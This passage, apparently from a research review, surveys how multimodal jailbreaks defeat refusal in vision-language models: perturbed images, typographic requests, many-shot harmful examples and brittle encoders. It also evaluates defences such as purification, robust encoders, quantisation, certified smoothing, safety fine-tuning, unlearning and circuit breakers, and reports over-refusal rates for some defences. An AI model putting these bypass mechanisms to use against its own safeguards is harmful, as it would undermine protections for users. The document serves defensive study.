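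Models can also comply with requests they judge harmful when no image is involved. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) cites earlier evidence that some jailbreaks weaken refusal without reversing that judgement.

These interventions mostly involved models from 2023, and blank images had little effect on the newer models in *MMJailBench*. However, an image's meaning still matters. Wang and colleagues found that official-looking documents and dangerous scenes produced increasingly different activations in the later layers of Gemma 3 12B. In the layer where the difference grew most sharply, attention to the words naming the harmful task was also lower when the image was a document. They did not change the activations, so this evidence is only correlational.

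### Harmful meaning that arrives too late

*Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* (2025) places the layers most involved in safety early in the model and those that combine picture and text in the middle. The model may therefore judge a request before it has worked out the meaning that should make it refuse. Azulay and colleagues' finding that words for a replaced object stayed detectable in later layers is consistent with this order. Both findings come from reading activations, which can show when a meaning becomes detectable but not whether the model uses it.

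If safety judgements come too early, they should form before the model's answers to ordinary questions about the same picture. Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) test this most directly in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*. They made 60 pairs of pictures that differed only in one small region, such as the colour of a traffic light, and added a question to each, such as "Can I cross now?" They asked three VLMs whether each combination was safe and, separately, what the changed region showed. The models judged a dangerous picture safe in 78 cases, and in 61 of those they correctly identified the dangerous detail.

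To trace the judgement, Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues copied activations from the safe picture's run into the dangerous picture's run, one layer at a time. If the answer changed to "safe", the copied activations carried the judgement. It started in the vectors for the changed region, moved to those for the text after the picture, and then reached the last input position, from which the model predicts its answer. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the judgement reached that position at layer 44 of 64. The answer to the ordinary question also arrived at layer 44, and in the other two models the gap was at most two layers, so the safety judgement did not arrive noticeably earlier than the ordinary answer.

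The failure usually occurred because information about the hazard did not pass from the picture to the text. When a model detected a hazard but missed its significance, the vectors for the text after the picture moved only 9% to 20% as far towards "unsafe" as they did in correctly judged cases. With the ordinary question, they moved 75% to 85% as far. Strengthening the attention from this text to the most relevant parts of the picture recovered 32 of 59 missed hazards. The same boost in later layers recovered only one, so timing also matters.

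This study also weakens the claim that safety behaviour is confined to text. In a second set of pairs, the picture stayed the same and the question differed by one word. A direction computed from the picture pairs changed the judgements for the word pairs, and vice versa. Removing the direction erased at least 72% of the difference between safe and unsafe judgements. The models seem to use much the same mechanism for both modalities, provided the information reaches it. The main pattern also appeared in two models from 2026, Gemma 4 26B and Muse Glimmer 30B.

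The researchers asked the models outright whether something was safe, and the hazards were mostly everyday accidents. A model that gets a disguised request for help with a crime isn't asked to consider safety, so it may also fail in other ways.

### Encoders that safety training never touched

Developers often train image and audio encoders long before anyone trains the full model to refuse requests. Jain and colleagues argue that the encoders inherit adversarial weaknesses from this training, and that their errors spread to the rest of the model. If so, a computed perturbation should work even when the user asks a harmless question and the model has nothing to refuse.

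The misdescription attacks on GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 support this, as do the perturbed pictures that ImageBind matched with unrelated text. Researchers changed the input and saw the effect on the embedding or the answer, so the evidence is causal even though nobody edited the activations directly.

Brittle encoders only partly explain jailbreaks. If the weakness lay only in the encoder, a jailbreak image should work on any model with the same encoder, yet Schaeffer and colleagues found that such images usually failed to transfer between models. Optimised strings of text can also defeat refusals without an image encoder. The language model therefore has weaknesses of its own, and images give attackers another way to exploit them.

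### Examples that tip a model into a harmful mode

An attacker can also fill the prompt with examples of harmful requests, each followed by a compliant answer. Language models can follow patterns in such examples without any change to their parameters, an ability known as in-context learning. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, treat a model as a mixture of two modes of answering, one safe and one harmful. Safety training makes the harmful mode unlikely but does not remove it. Each example then counts as evidence for one mode or the other:

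log-odds of the harmful mode = log[λ / (1 − λ)] + e_1 + e_2 + ... + e_k

Here λ is the probability of the harmful mode before any examples. The evidence from example i is e_i, which is positive for harmful examples and negative for safe ones. If λ is 5% and e_i is 0.5 for each harmful example, the probability of the harmful mode rises to 28% after four harmful examples, 74% after eight and 96% after twelve.

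If this account is right, attacks should succeed more often with more harmful examples, a larger share of them, stronger perturbations, and a wider variety of subjects. All four trends appeared in each of the seven models tested. With perturbed pictures, the success rate on GPT-5.4 was 15.8% with no examples, 33.6% with four, 44.5% with eight and 52.2% with twelve. With text attacks it rose from 10.8% to 46.9%, so the effect does not depend on pictures. The test set includes legal, financial and health advice, so these rates are a poor measure of dangerous compliance.

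Zhang and colleagues also fitted a curve to some of their results and used it to predict the rest, with an average error of 3.1 percentage points. The fit is good, but simple imitation would also explain why more harmful examples make a model more harmful. The prediction about variety is less impressive because the researchers added a term to the equation that discounts similar examples.

Their evidence from inside the model is weaker. Two clusters fitted the activations from Qwen3-VL-8B better than one, three or four, but the researchers collected those activations under different sets of examples, so the clusters could reflect different kinds of prompt instead of two modes of answering. Nobody moved activations from one cluster to the other to see whether the answers changed.

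The account led to a defence that adds safe examples to the prompt. A classifier scores each input for risk, and the system answers low-risk requests normally, refuses high-risk ones, and inserts five safe examples before the rest. On Qwen3-VL-8B, this defence cut the success rate of image attacks from 57.7% to 25.6%, while the average score on ordinary tasks fell only from 72.1 to 71.5. Without the outright refusals, inserting examples still cut the success rate to 34.9%, which supports the idea that safe examples count as evidence.

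However, safe examples seem to have less effect than harmful ones. Adding four safe examples to four harmful ones lowered the attack success rate by only about eight percentage points on Qwen3-VL-8B and three on GPT-5.4. The defence also depends on its classifier. When attackers designed inputs to fool the classifier, the success rate rose to 46.8%, or 40.8% with a more robust version.

### Which attacks each explanation covers

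The case that shifted activations cause these failures rests on interventions by Zou and colleagues, Wei and colleagues and the *VLM-Guard* team. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues also intervened, and their results fit a failure to pass information on better than a simple delay. The activation findings in *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation*, *MMJailBench* and the study of in-context examples are correlational. Nearly all this work concerns images, and the measurements of Qwen2-Audio's refusal direction described earlier were exploratory.

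| Explanation | Attacks it covers | Attacks it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training covered mostly text | Requests that a model refuses as text but answers as a picture or speech | Requests that succeed more often as text |
| Activations shift away from refusal | Typed harmful requests that succeed when someone adds a picture | Misdescription and false medical findings, where there is nothing to refuse |
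| Meaning arrives too late or is not passed on | Harmless-looking pictures and text that are harmful together | Plainly typed harmful requests with a blank or perturbed picture |
| Encoders are brittle | Misdescription and pictures tuned to a harmful concept | Readable writing, ordinary scenes and clear speech |
| Examples favour a harmful mode | Prompts filled with harmful examples, in one message or over several turns | Single requests without examples |

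Some attacks need more than one explanation. HADES works only if the model correctly recognises the keyword and scene in the attack, but the attack also uses a computed image that exploits the model's weaknesses.

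## Defences that clean the input or harden the encoder

A computed perturbation in an image works only if its effect reaches the language model. A defender can rebuild the image before the encoder receives it, replace it with a caption, train the encoder to react less to small changes, or round off the encoder's output. None of these methods requires new safety training for the language model.

### Rebuilding the picture

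Purification is meant to remove the perturbation while keeping the picture. One method compresses the image, which discards fine detail, and then decompresses it. Another, DiffPure, adds random noise and then removes it with a diffusion model.

The noise by itself does little to weaken the attack. In the earlier linear example, random noise ten times as strong as the perturbation would typically shift the score by only 0.04, compared with the perturbation's 1.5. But the noise also masks the perturbation, and the diffusion model then restores only the kinds of detail it learned from its training pictures, such as fur and grass. Stronger noise masks more of the perturbation, but also more of the picture's real detail.

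Akbarian and colleagues (2025) used rebuilding to nearly eliminate adversarial illusions on ImageBind. Results for jailbreaks are less clear. Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks*, tested DiffPure on two versions of LLaVA, using Qi and colleagues' attack and 100 prompts that invite toxic replies. With perturbations of up to 16/255, DiffPure's stronger noise setting cut the share of toxic replies from 43% to 38% on one version and from 52% to 40% on the other. At 128/255, the shares fell from 62% to 33% and from 65% to 42%.

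Purification left similar amounts of toxicity at both strengths, so the prompts may account for most of what remained. The study has no results for unperturbed pictures that could confirm this. Its figures are also rough, because in several rows more replies count as "toxic" than as having any toxic attribute.

The main drawback is having to run a diffusion model on every picture. Hossain and Imteaj did not measure how well LLaVA handled ordinary pictures after purification. A request written in large letters would probably survive purification, since a purifier that erased lettering would also ruin photos of road signs.

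### Replacing the picture with a caption

If a model refuses harmful text more reliably than harmful pictures, turning the picture into text should restore its refusals. Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, built a defence on this idea, called ECSO. It has four steps:

1. The model answers the request as usual.
2. The same model judges whether its answer is harmful. If not, the user receives that answer.
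3. If the answer is harmful, the model describes the picture in words, with the user's question in mind.
4. The model answers again from the description alone, with a reminder to be harmless and ethical.

Two observations led to this design. Four of five VLMs gave harmless answers to only about 20% of harmful typed requests when an innocent picture was attached, but to nearly all of them without the picture. The models could also recognise harm in their own answers. LLaVA-1.5-7B, for example, correctly classified more than 95% of 1,000 answers.

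On that model, ECSO raised the share of harmless answers by 42.2 percentage points, to 90.3%, for the MM-SafetyBench pictures with written phrases. For typed harmful requests with innocent pictures, the share rose by 71.3 points, to 91.8%. Gou and colleagues consider removing the picture the key to these gains, but their test only partly supports this. When they left the picture in at the last step, the share for typed requests was still 85.6%. Removing the picture therefore accounted for about 6 of the 71 points, and the self-check, the caption and the reminder accounted for the rest. Leaving the picture in lowered the share more on MM-SafetyBench, where the harmful content is in the picture.

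Gou and colleagues found almost no loss on ordinary tasks, and the self-check wrongly flagged less than 5% of harmless requests. A later test in *Q-MLLM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found false alarms on 10.7% of neutral images, and the paper reports that ECSO takes four times the usual computation when an image is toxic. Captions can also omit details the user needs. In one of Gou and colleagues' examples, a question depended on where two elephants stood, and a caption written without the question in mind led to a wrong answer.

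ECSO cannot correct a misperception, because the caption relies on the same encoder. If a perturbation makes a dog look like a bicycle to the model, the caption will mention a bicycle. The self-check would also miss false reports about the altered medical scans, because those reports contain nothing forbidden. Given the *MMJailBench* results for typed instructions, converting the image to text may no longer make the model more likely to refuse.

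### Training the encoder on perturbed pictures

A robust encoder gives a perturbed picture nearly the same embedding as the original. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained such an encoder with a method called FARE. For each training picture x, the loss is

L(x) = max ‖φ(z) − φ_0(x)‖² over all z with ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε

φ is the encoder in training and φ_0 is a frozen copy of the original CLIP encoder. Projected gradient descent first searches for the picture z, within the limit ε, whose embedding is furthest from the original embedding. Training then adjusts φ to bring the embedding of z closer to the original. In the toy example, a perturbation that moves the dog photo's embedding from (3, 4) to (5, 0) gives a loss of 2² + 4² = 20. If the embedding moved only to (3.5, 3.5) after training, the loss would be 0.5.

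FARE trains the new encoder to match the original encoder's output, so a VLM built on CLIP can use the new encoder without retraining. FARE needs no labels or captions, and it took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA-1.5 produce six chosen sentences, such as advice to sell stocks, using 25 pictures for each. With perturbations of up to 4/255, the attack succeeded every time on the original encoder and never on the encoder trained against perturbations of that size. But preventing one exact sentence is easier than keeping the answers correct. The next table gives average scores on four captioning and question-answering tasks when the attacker only tried to make the answers worse.

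| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5 | Ordinary pictures | Perturbed by up to 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 1.0 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 71.1 | 20.1 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 65.0 | 26.3 |

The more robust encoder lost 11 points on ordinary pictures, and under attack it still lost more than half of what remained.

Schlarmann and colleagues also ran a small jailbreak test with 40 harmful requests. With the original encoder, LLaVA gave harmful answers to 12 requests when shown an ordinary picture and 24 when shown a picture perturbed by up to 16/255. With the FARE encoder, it gave 13 and 15. The FARE encoder blocked most of the attack's added effect but did not prevent the harmful answers that LLaVA would give without an attack. They call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness. In Hossain and Imteaj's test at the same perturbation strength, replacing CLIP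 with the FARE encoder raised the share of toxic replies from one version of LLaVA from 43% to 48%.

A related method compares the directions of embeddings instead of the distance between them. Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Sim-CLIP*, minimise

L = −½ [cos(R_p, sg(R_c)) + cos(R_c, sg(R_p))]

where R_c and R_p are the embeddings of the clean and perturbed pictures. The marker sg, for "stop-gradient", means that training treats that vector as a constant. Without it, the encoder could reach a perfect score by giving every picture the same embedding.

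The two teams disagree about what an encoder should preserve. Hossain and Imteaj argue that distances become uninformative in high-dimensional spaces, so direction is a better guide to meaning. Schlarmann and colleagues had criticised an earlier cosine-based method because it lets the length of each vector change, and many VLMs use length as well as direction. For instance, the vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine similarity of 1 but lie 5 units apart.

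The published scores do not establish whether Sim-CLIP is more robust than FARE. Hossain and Imteaj report captioning scores of 90.3 for Sim-CLIP and 83.5 for FARE on images perturbed by up to 4/255. Schlarmann and colleagues measured only 40.9 for FARE with the same VLM, dataset and perturbation limit. The undefended encoder also scored higher in Hossain and Imteaj's test (13.5 against 3.1), so their attack was probably weaker.

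An extended version, Sim-CLIP+, reduced the success rate of a different perturbed-image jailbreak from 28% to 15% on one version of LLaVA and from 34% to 19.3% on the other. It was much less effective against HADES, which relies only partly on a computed perturbation. HADES's success rate fell from 82–96% to 64–74%.

These experiments used VLMs from 2023 with an unmodified CLIP encoder. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) tries to improve the training by using better text, but still concentrates on CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues suggest that developers could apply FARE to newer VLMs after training them fully, but they did not test this. The misdescription attacks on GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 showed that any protection the latest commercial models have against small perturbations is far from complete.

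### Rounding embeddings to a fixed list

Quantisation replaces each picture embedding with the nearest entry in a fixed list, called a codebook. Text is already hard for an attacker to search, and this makes pictures harder to search too. Zhao and colleagues' Q-MLLM has 16,000 codebook entries for patches and another 128 for whole pictures.

If a codebook contains only (3, 4) and (5, 0), and a perturbation moves a patch from (3, 4) to (3.3, 3.7), the nearest entry is still (3, 4), so the language model receives the same input as it would without the attack. The two entries are about 4.5 apart, so an attacker has to push the patch more than 2.2 units straight towards the other entry before the nearest entry changes. Rounding to the nearest entry also leaves the attacker without a useful gradient, because a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the output. In one of Zhao and colleagues'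 tests, the attack on Q-MLLM stopped making progress after about 250 steps, while the same attack on LLaVA-1.5 kept improving.

Zhao and colleagues ran a small set of labelled images through the encoder and noted which whole-picture entries matched mostly images of pornography, blood, weapons and other unwanted subjects. Q-MLLM refuses any picture that matches one of those entries.

Zhao and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter Q-MLLM with LLaVA-1.5, with and without ECSO. The table gives the share of attacks that failed, as judged by GPT-4o.

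| Attack | No defence | ECSO | Q-MLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed image (ImgJP), up to 16/255 | 54.4% | 87.3% | 100% |
| Perturbed image (ImgJP), no limit | 26.2% | 86.9% | 100% |
| Qi and colleagues' attack, no limit | 50.0% | 70.0% | 97.5% |
| FigStep | 43.0% | 62.6% | 96.6% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 64.8% | 83.8% | 96.5% |
| Harmful photos, request to describe them | 1.0% | 52.8% | 75.9% |

The first three rows fit the theory. The single failure in the third row was a request that the model also answered without a picture. The FigStep result is more surprising, because its pictures contain plain writing and no perturbation. Zhao and colleagues suggest that rounding degrades the harmful content. If so, the model may be safer partly because it reads less well, which would also affect harmless text such as a menu. Their two main tests of usefulness cover science questions and spotting objects,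 and neither measures reading separately. On the object test, the average score fell from 83.3 to 78.9.

Q-MLLM adds about 5% to the time per answer and wrongly flags 3.6% of neutral images. Its larger drawback is that developers have to train the connector and codebooks and then adapt the language model to the rounded vectors. This took about 30 GPU-hours for a small model and would take far more for a large one.

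Zhao and colleagues offer no guarantee against attacks that search at random instead of following a gradient. Q-MLLM's rounding step is also only a partial obstacle to attacks that do follow one, because training uses an approximate gradient for that step and an attacker with white-box access could try the same.

### What a guarantee covers

The tests above show only that particular attacks failed. Randomised smoothing provides a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can succeed. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, make many copies of a picture, add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classify each copy, and return the most common class. With two classes, if the winner has probability p, the result cannot change for any perturbation shorter than

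R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Length here means ‖δ‖₂, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a normal distribution below a given number of standard deviations from the mean, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The proof starts from the fact that a perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the shifted cloud still overlaps the old one. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would suffer most from the shift while still giving the winner probability p on the original picture. Even for that classifier, the winner's probability after the shift is

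Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂ / σ)

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than R. The proof needs no assumptions about the classifier's design, so it applies to networks of any size.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the radius is about 0.32. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Changing each by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length √150,528 × 8/255, or about 12, which is 38 times the radius. A perturbation of length 0.32, spread evenly over the picture, would change each value by a fifth of one brightness step.

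Greater agreement among the copies helps only a little. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all gave the same answer, the radius at 99.9% confidence would be about 0.95. A radius of 12 with p = 0.9 would require σ = 9.5, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1, and noise that strong would hide the picture completely. Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet, a standard set of photos, show the same trade-off. They certified a correct answer for 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5 but only 12% at a radius of 3. The noise needed for the larger radius also lowered ordinary accuracy from 67% to 44%.

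A perturbation outside the radius may still fail, but the proof doesn't cover it. Most of the attacks described earlier use perturbations far larger than the certified radius, so confidence in a defence at 8/255 or 16/255 has to come from testing.

Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, extended the method to models that write text. They keep the typed request fixed, add noise to the picture, and have a judge label each reply as harmful or harmless. The certificate then covers the majority label, so it can guarantee that a refusal remains a refusal. If the judge is wrong a share e of the time and labels a share q of the replies harmless, the true share is

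p = (q − e) / (1 − 2e)

For q = 0.9 and e = 0.05, p is about 0.94. The formula assumes the judge makes both kinds of mistake equally often.

Standard certification would need 10,000 to 100,000 replies for every input, which is impractical for a large VLM. Seferis and colleagues calculate that a hundredth or a thousandth as many would be enough, with little loss on average. In the best case, where all the replies agree, cutting the number of replies from 100,000 to 1,000 would shrink the radius in the example above from 0.95 to 0.62.

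An attacker may also change the text. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that separate certificates for the picture and the text do not guarantee robustness when both change. Suppose a filter blocks requests that score at least 0.5 and gives a harmful pair 0.9. A permitted change to either the picture or the text might lower the score to 0.6, which would leave the request blocked, but both changes together could get it through. Delattre and colleagues derive a single certificate that covers a limited change to the picture together with a limited number of changed tokens. They tested it on memes whose picture and caption are harmful only in combination. An alternative method that hides random parts of both inputs could not certify any of these memes.

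### Legible pictures and combined defences

All these certificates cover inputs close to a given one, but an attacker who writes a harmful request in a picture doesn't need to stay close to any particular input. Purification and robust encoders have the same limitation by design, because they aim to preserve what an ordinary picture means. The better they do this, the more reliably they pass on a readable harmful request or a recognisable harmful scene. The results for HADES on Sim-CLIP+ are consistent with the encoder weakening the computed part of the attack and leaving the rest intact.

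Defenders can reply that no single method is meant to stop every attack. In their survey of jailbreaks, Liu and colleagues place defences at the same four levels as attacks, and a developer can use several at once. This reply holds if the defences fail on different attacks. If three layers each stopped 90% of perturbed pictures, independently of one another, only one perturbed picture in a thousand would get past all three. But if none of the layers responded to legible writing, every written request would still get through.

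A combination of defences should therefore include at least one layer that responds to meaning. ECSO's self-check does this for answers, and Q-MLLM's whole-picture entries do it for a few subjects such as knives and pornography. Combining defences also increases false alarms. If ECSO and Q-MLLM raised false alarms independently, at the rates Zhao and colleagues measured, using both would wrongly flag about 14% of neutral images.

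## Defences that change the model's training or its activations

Purifiers and robust encoders do not stop a harmful request written legibly in an image. To stop one, developers have to change how the language model responds, either by training it further or by altering its activations while it runs.

### Safety training with pictures

The simplest remedy is to include pictures in refusal training. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) introduced a dataset for this called VLGuard, with 2,000 images and about 3,000 instructions and answers. Roughly half the images are harmful, such as hateful memes, and each comes with one instruction and a refusal that explains the harm. Each harmless image comes with a harmless instruction, which gets a normal answer, and a harmful one, which gets a refusal, so the model has to read the instruction to know whether to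 refuse.

Zong and colleagues also found that visual training had weakened some models' existing refusals. Llama 2 Chat answered none of a set of harmful typed requests, but MiniGPT-v2, a VLM built on it, answered 19%. The rise was smaller for LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 3.3% to 6.5%. Llama Guard flagged 247 examples in LLaVA's training data as harmful, and retraining without them lowered the rate only to 5.8%, so they explain only part of the rise. Other studies found little sign that visual training weakens refusals, so the effect probably varies by model.

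They then fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard, with and without 5,000 ordinary examples, and trained another copy on text-only safety data plus the same ordinary examples. The table shows the share of requests that each version answered. A high figure is good in the last column, which covers harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program.

| Extra training | Harmful text | FigStep | Harmful request, harmless picture | Harmful picture | Harmless question |
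|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | 90.4% | 87.5% | 72.6% | 91.2% |
| Text-only safety data, ordinary data | 0.0% | 87.0% | 85.1% | 56.6% | – |
| VLGuard, ordinary data | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 80.8% |
| VLGuard alone | – | – | 0.5% | 0.0% | 41.6% |

Training on VLGuard and ordinary data for less than an hour on two GPUs nearly eliminated harmful answers, but answers to harmless questions fell by ten points. Without the ordinary data, they fell by 50 points. Neither drop showed up in the average score on two standard visual question-answering tests, which was 61.4 before training, 62.8 with VLGuard and ordinary data, and 61.6 with VLGuard alone, even though the model trained on VLGuard alone refused most of the harmless questions.

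Newer models have less to gain, at least against FigStep, as the retest by Azulay and colleagues showed.

VLGuard gave much less protection against computed perturbations. Under the image attack from Qi and colleagues, 38% of the fine-tuned model's replies were toxic, compared with 49% for the original. Zong and colleagues left white-box attacks to future work and described their method as an initial layer of safety.

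Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) later found in *Safety Mirage* that slightly rewording harmful requests also got past much of the protection. The same sensitivity to wording made over-refusal worse. A VLGuard-trained LLaVA refused 4.5% of harmless requests as originally worded, but 91.8% when they were reworded to begin with "Share", which opened only harmful requests in VLGuard's training data. The model had apparently learned to refuse partly based on wording, which is easier than learning to recognise harm.

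### Can text training protect against pictures?

The text-only row in the table suggests that it can't. But Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, report that unlearning harmful text also protects a model against pictures. Unlearning is training that tries to remove a behaviour or a piece of knowledge while keeping everything else. Their method minimises

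L = −0.5 L_harm + L_refuse + L_keep

L_harm falls as a harmful answer becomes more likely, so the minus sign pushes the model away from such answers. L_refuse falls as a refusal becomes more likely. L_keep measures how far the model's answers to harmless prompts have drifted from the original model's. Training used only text examples and changed only the language model's parameters.

After unlearning, the success rate of *Jailbreak in Pieces* on LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 75.7% to 7.5%, and that of a mixed collection of attacks with pictures fell from 37.5% to 1.8%. On LLaVA-1.6-7B, the same rates fell from 54.9% to 2.1% and from 40.7% to 1.6%. Accuracy on questions about ordinary pictures barely changed. On ordinary typed questions, a model that predicts human preferences scored the answers lower after unlearning. LLaVA-1.5's score fell from 0.49 to 0.31, while LLaVA-1.6's fell only from 1.25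 to 1.20.

Unlearning may have carried over to pictures, when refusal training on text did not, because it makes the harmful answer itself less likely, and the model has to write that answer as text however the request arrived. Refusal training teaches a model to recognise certain requests, and a request in a picture may not resemble any of them. Chakraborty and colleagues make a similar argument, that input from every modality ends up in the language model. This explanation is plausible, but the two studies used different data and mostly different tests, so the contrast may have other causes.

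Chakraborty and colleagues' stronger claim, that multimodal data add nothing, is not well supported. Unlearning with pictures did worse than textual unlearning, leaving a 28.5% success rate for *Jailbreak in Pieces* on LLaVA-1.5, but its harmful examples came only from the small FigStep set. When they trained refusals on a more varied set of attacks with pictures, the rate was 7.9%, almost the same as with textual unlearning. They also conclude that the range of harms in the data matters more than the modality, which fits their results better. The clearest advantage of text was shorter training, which took 2.2 hours compared with about 14 for the versions with pictures.

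Azulay and colleagues warn that the alignment gap affects models already in wide use. Those models may not have gone through unlearning, so the gap does not show that unlearning fails.

Chen and colleagues tried unlearning on VLGuard's images and requests. One version, RMU, pushes the model's internal vectors for harmful material towards a random direction. Under the rewording that had defeated ordinary fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 10.2% of the time against the RMU model and 55.0% of the time against a model fine-tuned on VLGuard. The RMU model refused only 7.6% of the reworded harmless requests. Its accuracy on one standard set of picture questions fell from 78.5% to 77.0%.

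However, 94% of the RMU-trained model's replies to the original harmful requests were irrelevant text, and only 5% were refusals. Irrelevant text counts as safe, but it would confuse a user who got it in reply to a legitimate question on a sensitive subject.

### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training prepares a model for perturbations by computing them during training. It solves a min-max problem:

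minimise over θ the average of [ max L(θ, x + δ) over all allowed δ ]

θ stands for the model's parameters, x for a harmful input and δ for the attacker's change. L is small when the model refuses. The inner step looks for the change that does most to prevent a refusal, and the outer step adjusts the parameters so that the model refuses anyway. Then the cycle repeats with a new attack on the updated model. FARE used the same kind of procedure on an image encoder, whereas *E²AT* (2025) applies it to the connector and trains against attacks on pictures and text together.

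In latent adversarial training, the attacker changes an internal vector instead of the input, so the inner loss becomes L(θ, h(x) + δ). This suits a multimodal model because a picture and a recording that cause the same internal shift have the same effect from that layer onwards. But some shifts may be impossible for any real input to cause, and training against them may make the model less useful.

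In either version, if the inner attack takes ten gradient steps, each update of the model needs about 11 rounds of computation instead of one. The developer also has to include ordinary examples in the training data, or the model can learn to refuse everything.

SafeMLLM, introduced by Yin, Cao and colleagues (2025) in *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks*, reduces the computation needed for adversarial training by attacking the vectors that enter the language model. It places one block of adjustable vectors before a harmful request, in place of a hostile picture, and another after it, in place of hostile text. The attack therefore doesn't have to run the image encoder or search through words. Training adjusts the connector and language model to refuse the request despite both blocks, while another loss term rewards good answers to ordinary questions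 about pictures.

The table shows average attack success rates on six versions of MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA. R2D2 and CAT are adversarial training methods for text models. Yin and colleagues applied them to the language model before connecting the image encoder.

| Attack | No defence | R2D2 | CAT | SafeMLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed image (ImgJP) | 64.0% | 32.0% | 19.8% | 1.5% |
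| Perturbed image (Qi and colleagues) | 35.8% | 12.0% | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| Optimised text (GCG) | 59.0% | 23.2% | 9.7% | 0.0% |
| Optimised text (AutoDAN) | 81.2% | 41.3% | 26.0% | 0.2% |
| FigStep | 35.0% | 26.0% | 18.7% | 0.0% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 16.5% | 11.4% | 7.9% | 0.1% |

R2D2 and CAT helped against every attack, so some protection learned from text carries over to pictures. They helped least against FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, which put readable harmful content in the picture. In the same study, VLGuard showed the opposite pattern on the two LLaVA models, cutting FigStep's success rate from 43% to 1% but ImgJP's only from 67% to 62%.

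Some models needed the loss term for ordinary questions. GPT-4 Turbo scored the answers to 100 such questions from 1 to 10. The 13-billion-parameter MiniGPT-4 scored 6.8 with the term but only 2.1 without it, largely because it kept refusing. LLaVA's score barely changed, from 7.3 without the term to 7.5 with it. As the VLGuard results showed, ordinary questions are a lenient test because over-refusal appears mostly on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

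All six models date from 2023 and complied readily when attacked, so there was plenty of room for improvement. Yin and colleagues also acknowledge that SafeMLLM may not work against attacks that use sound or video.

### Circuit breakers

Adversarial training still depends on which attacks the developer simulates. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) target the harmful output that any successful jailbreak must produce. Their training disrupts the internal states that lead to such output.

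The method compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. If h is an internal vector of the model in training, and h_0 is the frozen copy's vector for the same text, the two losses are

harmful text: max(0, cos(h, h_0))

text to keep: ‖h − h_0‖

The first loss pushes the vectors for harmful text until they are at right angles to the original ones, and the second trains the vectors for other text to stay the same. If the original vector for a harmful answer is (3, 4), training might move it to (4, −3), which has a cosine similarity of 0 with the original. Later layers then can't use the vector to continue the harmful answer, and the model refuses or produces incoherent text.

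Circuit breakers cut the average success rate of plain harmful requests and nine text-based or internal attacks on Mistral-7B from 76.7% to 9.8%. The rate for R2D2, the adversarially trained version, was 31.7%. On MT-Bench, which scores conversation out of 10, the original model got 7.60, the model with circuit breakers 7.53 and R2D2 6.00. On Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers cut the average success rate from 38.1% to 3.8% but raised the refusal rate on ordinary conversations from 2.2% to 6.2%.

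For the multimodal test, Zou and colleagues used LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B and 133 harmful requests with pictures. They added pictures to the training data, computed perturbations of up to 32/255 with white-box access, and judged the replies by hand. Circuit breakers cut compliance under attack by 84% relative to the original model, so a model that had complied with half of the requests would still comply with about 8% of them. Scores on two tests of visual ability stayed within 0.5% of the original.

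Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, later found circuit breakers' protection much weaker against attackers who optimise the language model's input vectors directly, though they caution that this result may not carry over to realistic attacks. Zou and colleagues had already called such access unrealistically strong. That objection is convincing for a chatbot that accepts only text, but less convincing for a VLM, because images also reach the language model as continuous vectors. However, the encoder and connector limit which vectors an attacker can produce.

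Chameleon processes images and text in one network. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (2024) reports that circuit breakers trained on text can also protect the model against jailbreak images, but that stronger white-box attacks weaken this defence.

Circuit breakers don't protect against attacks that seek a wrong answer that isn't harmful in itself. Zou and colleagues give the example of an attack that makes an image classifier assign the wrong label. The false reports on medical scans are a more serious case.

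### Steering the model while it runs

Steering leaves the parameters alone and adds a correcting vector to an activation:

h' = h + αv

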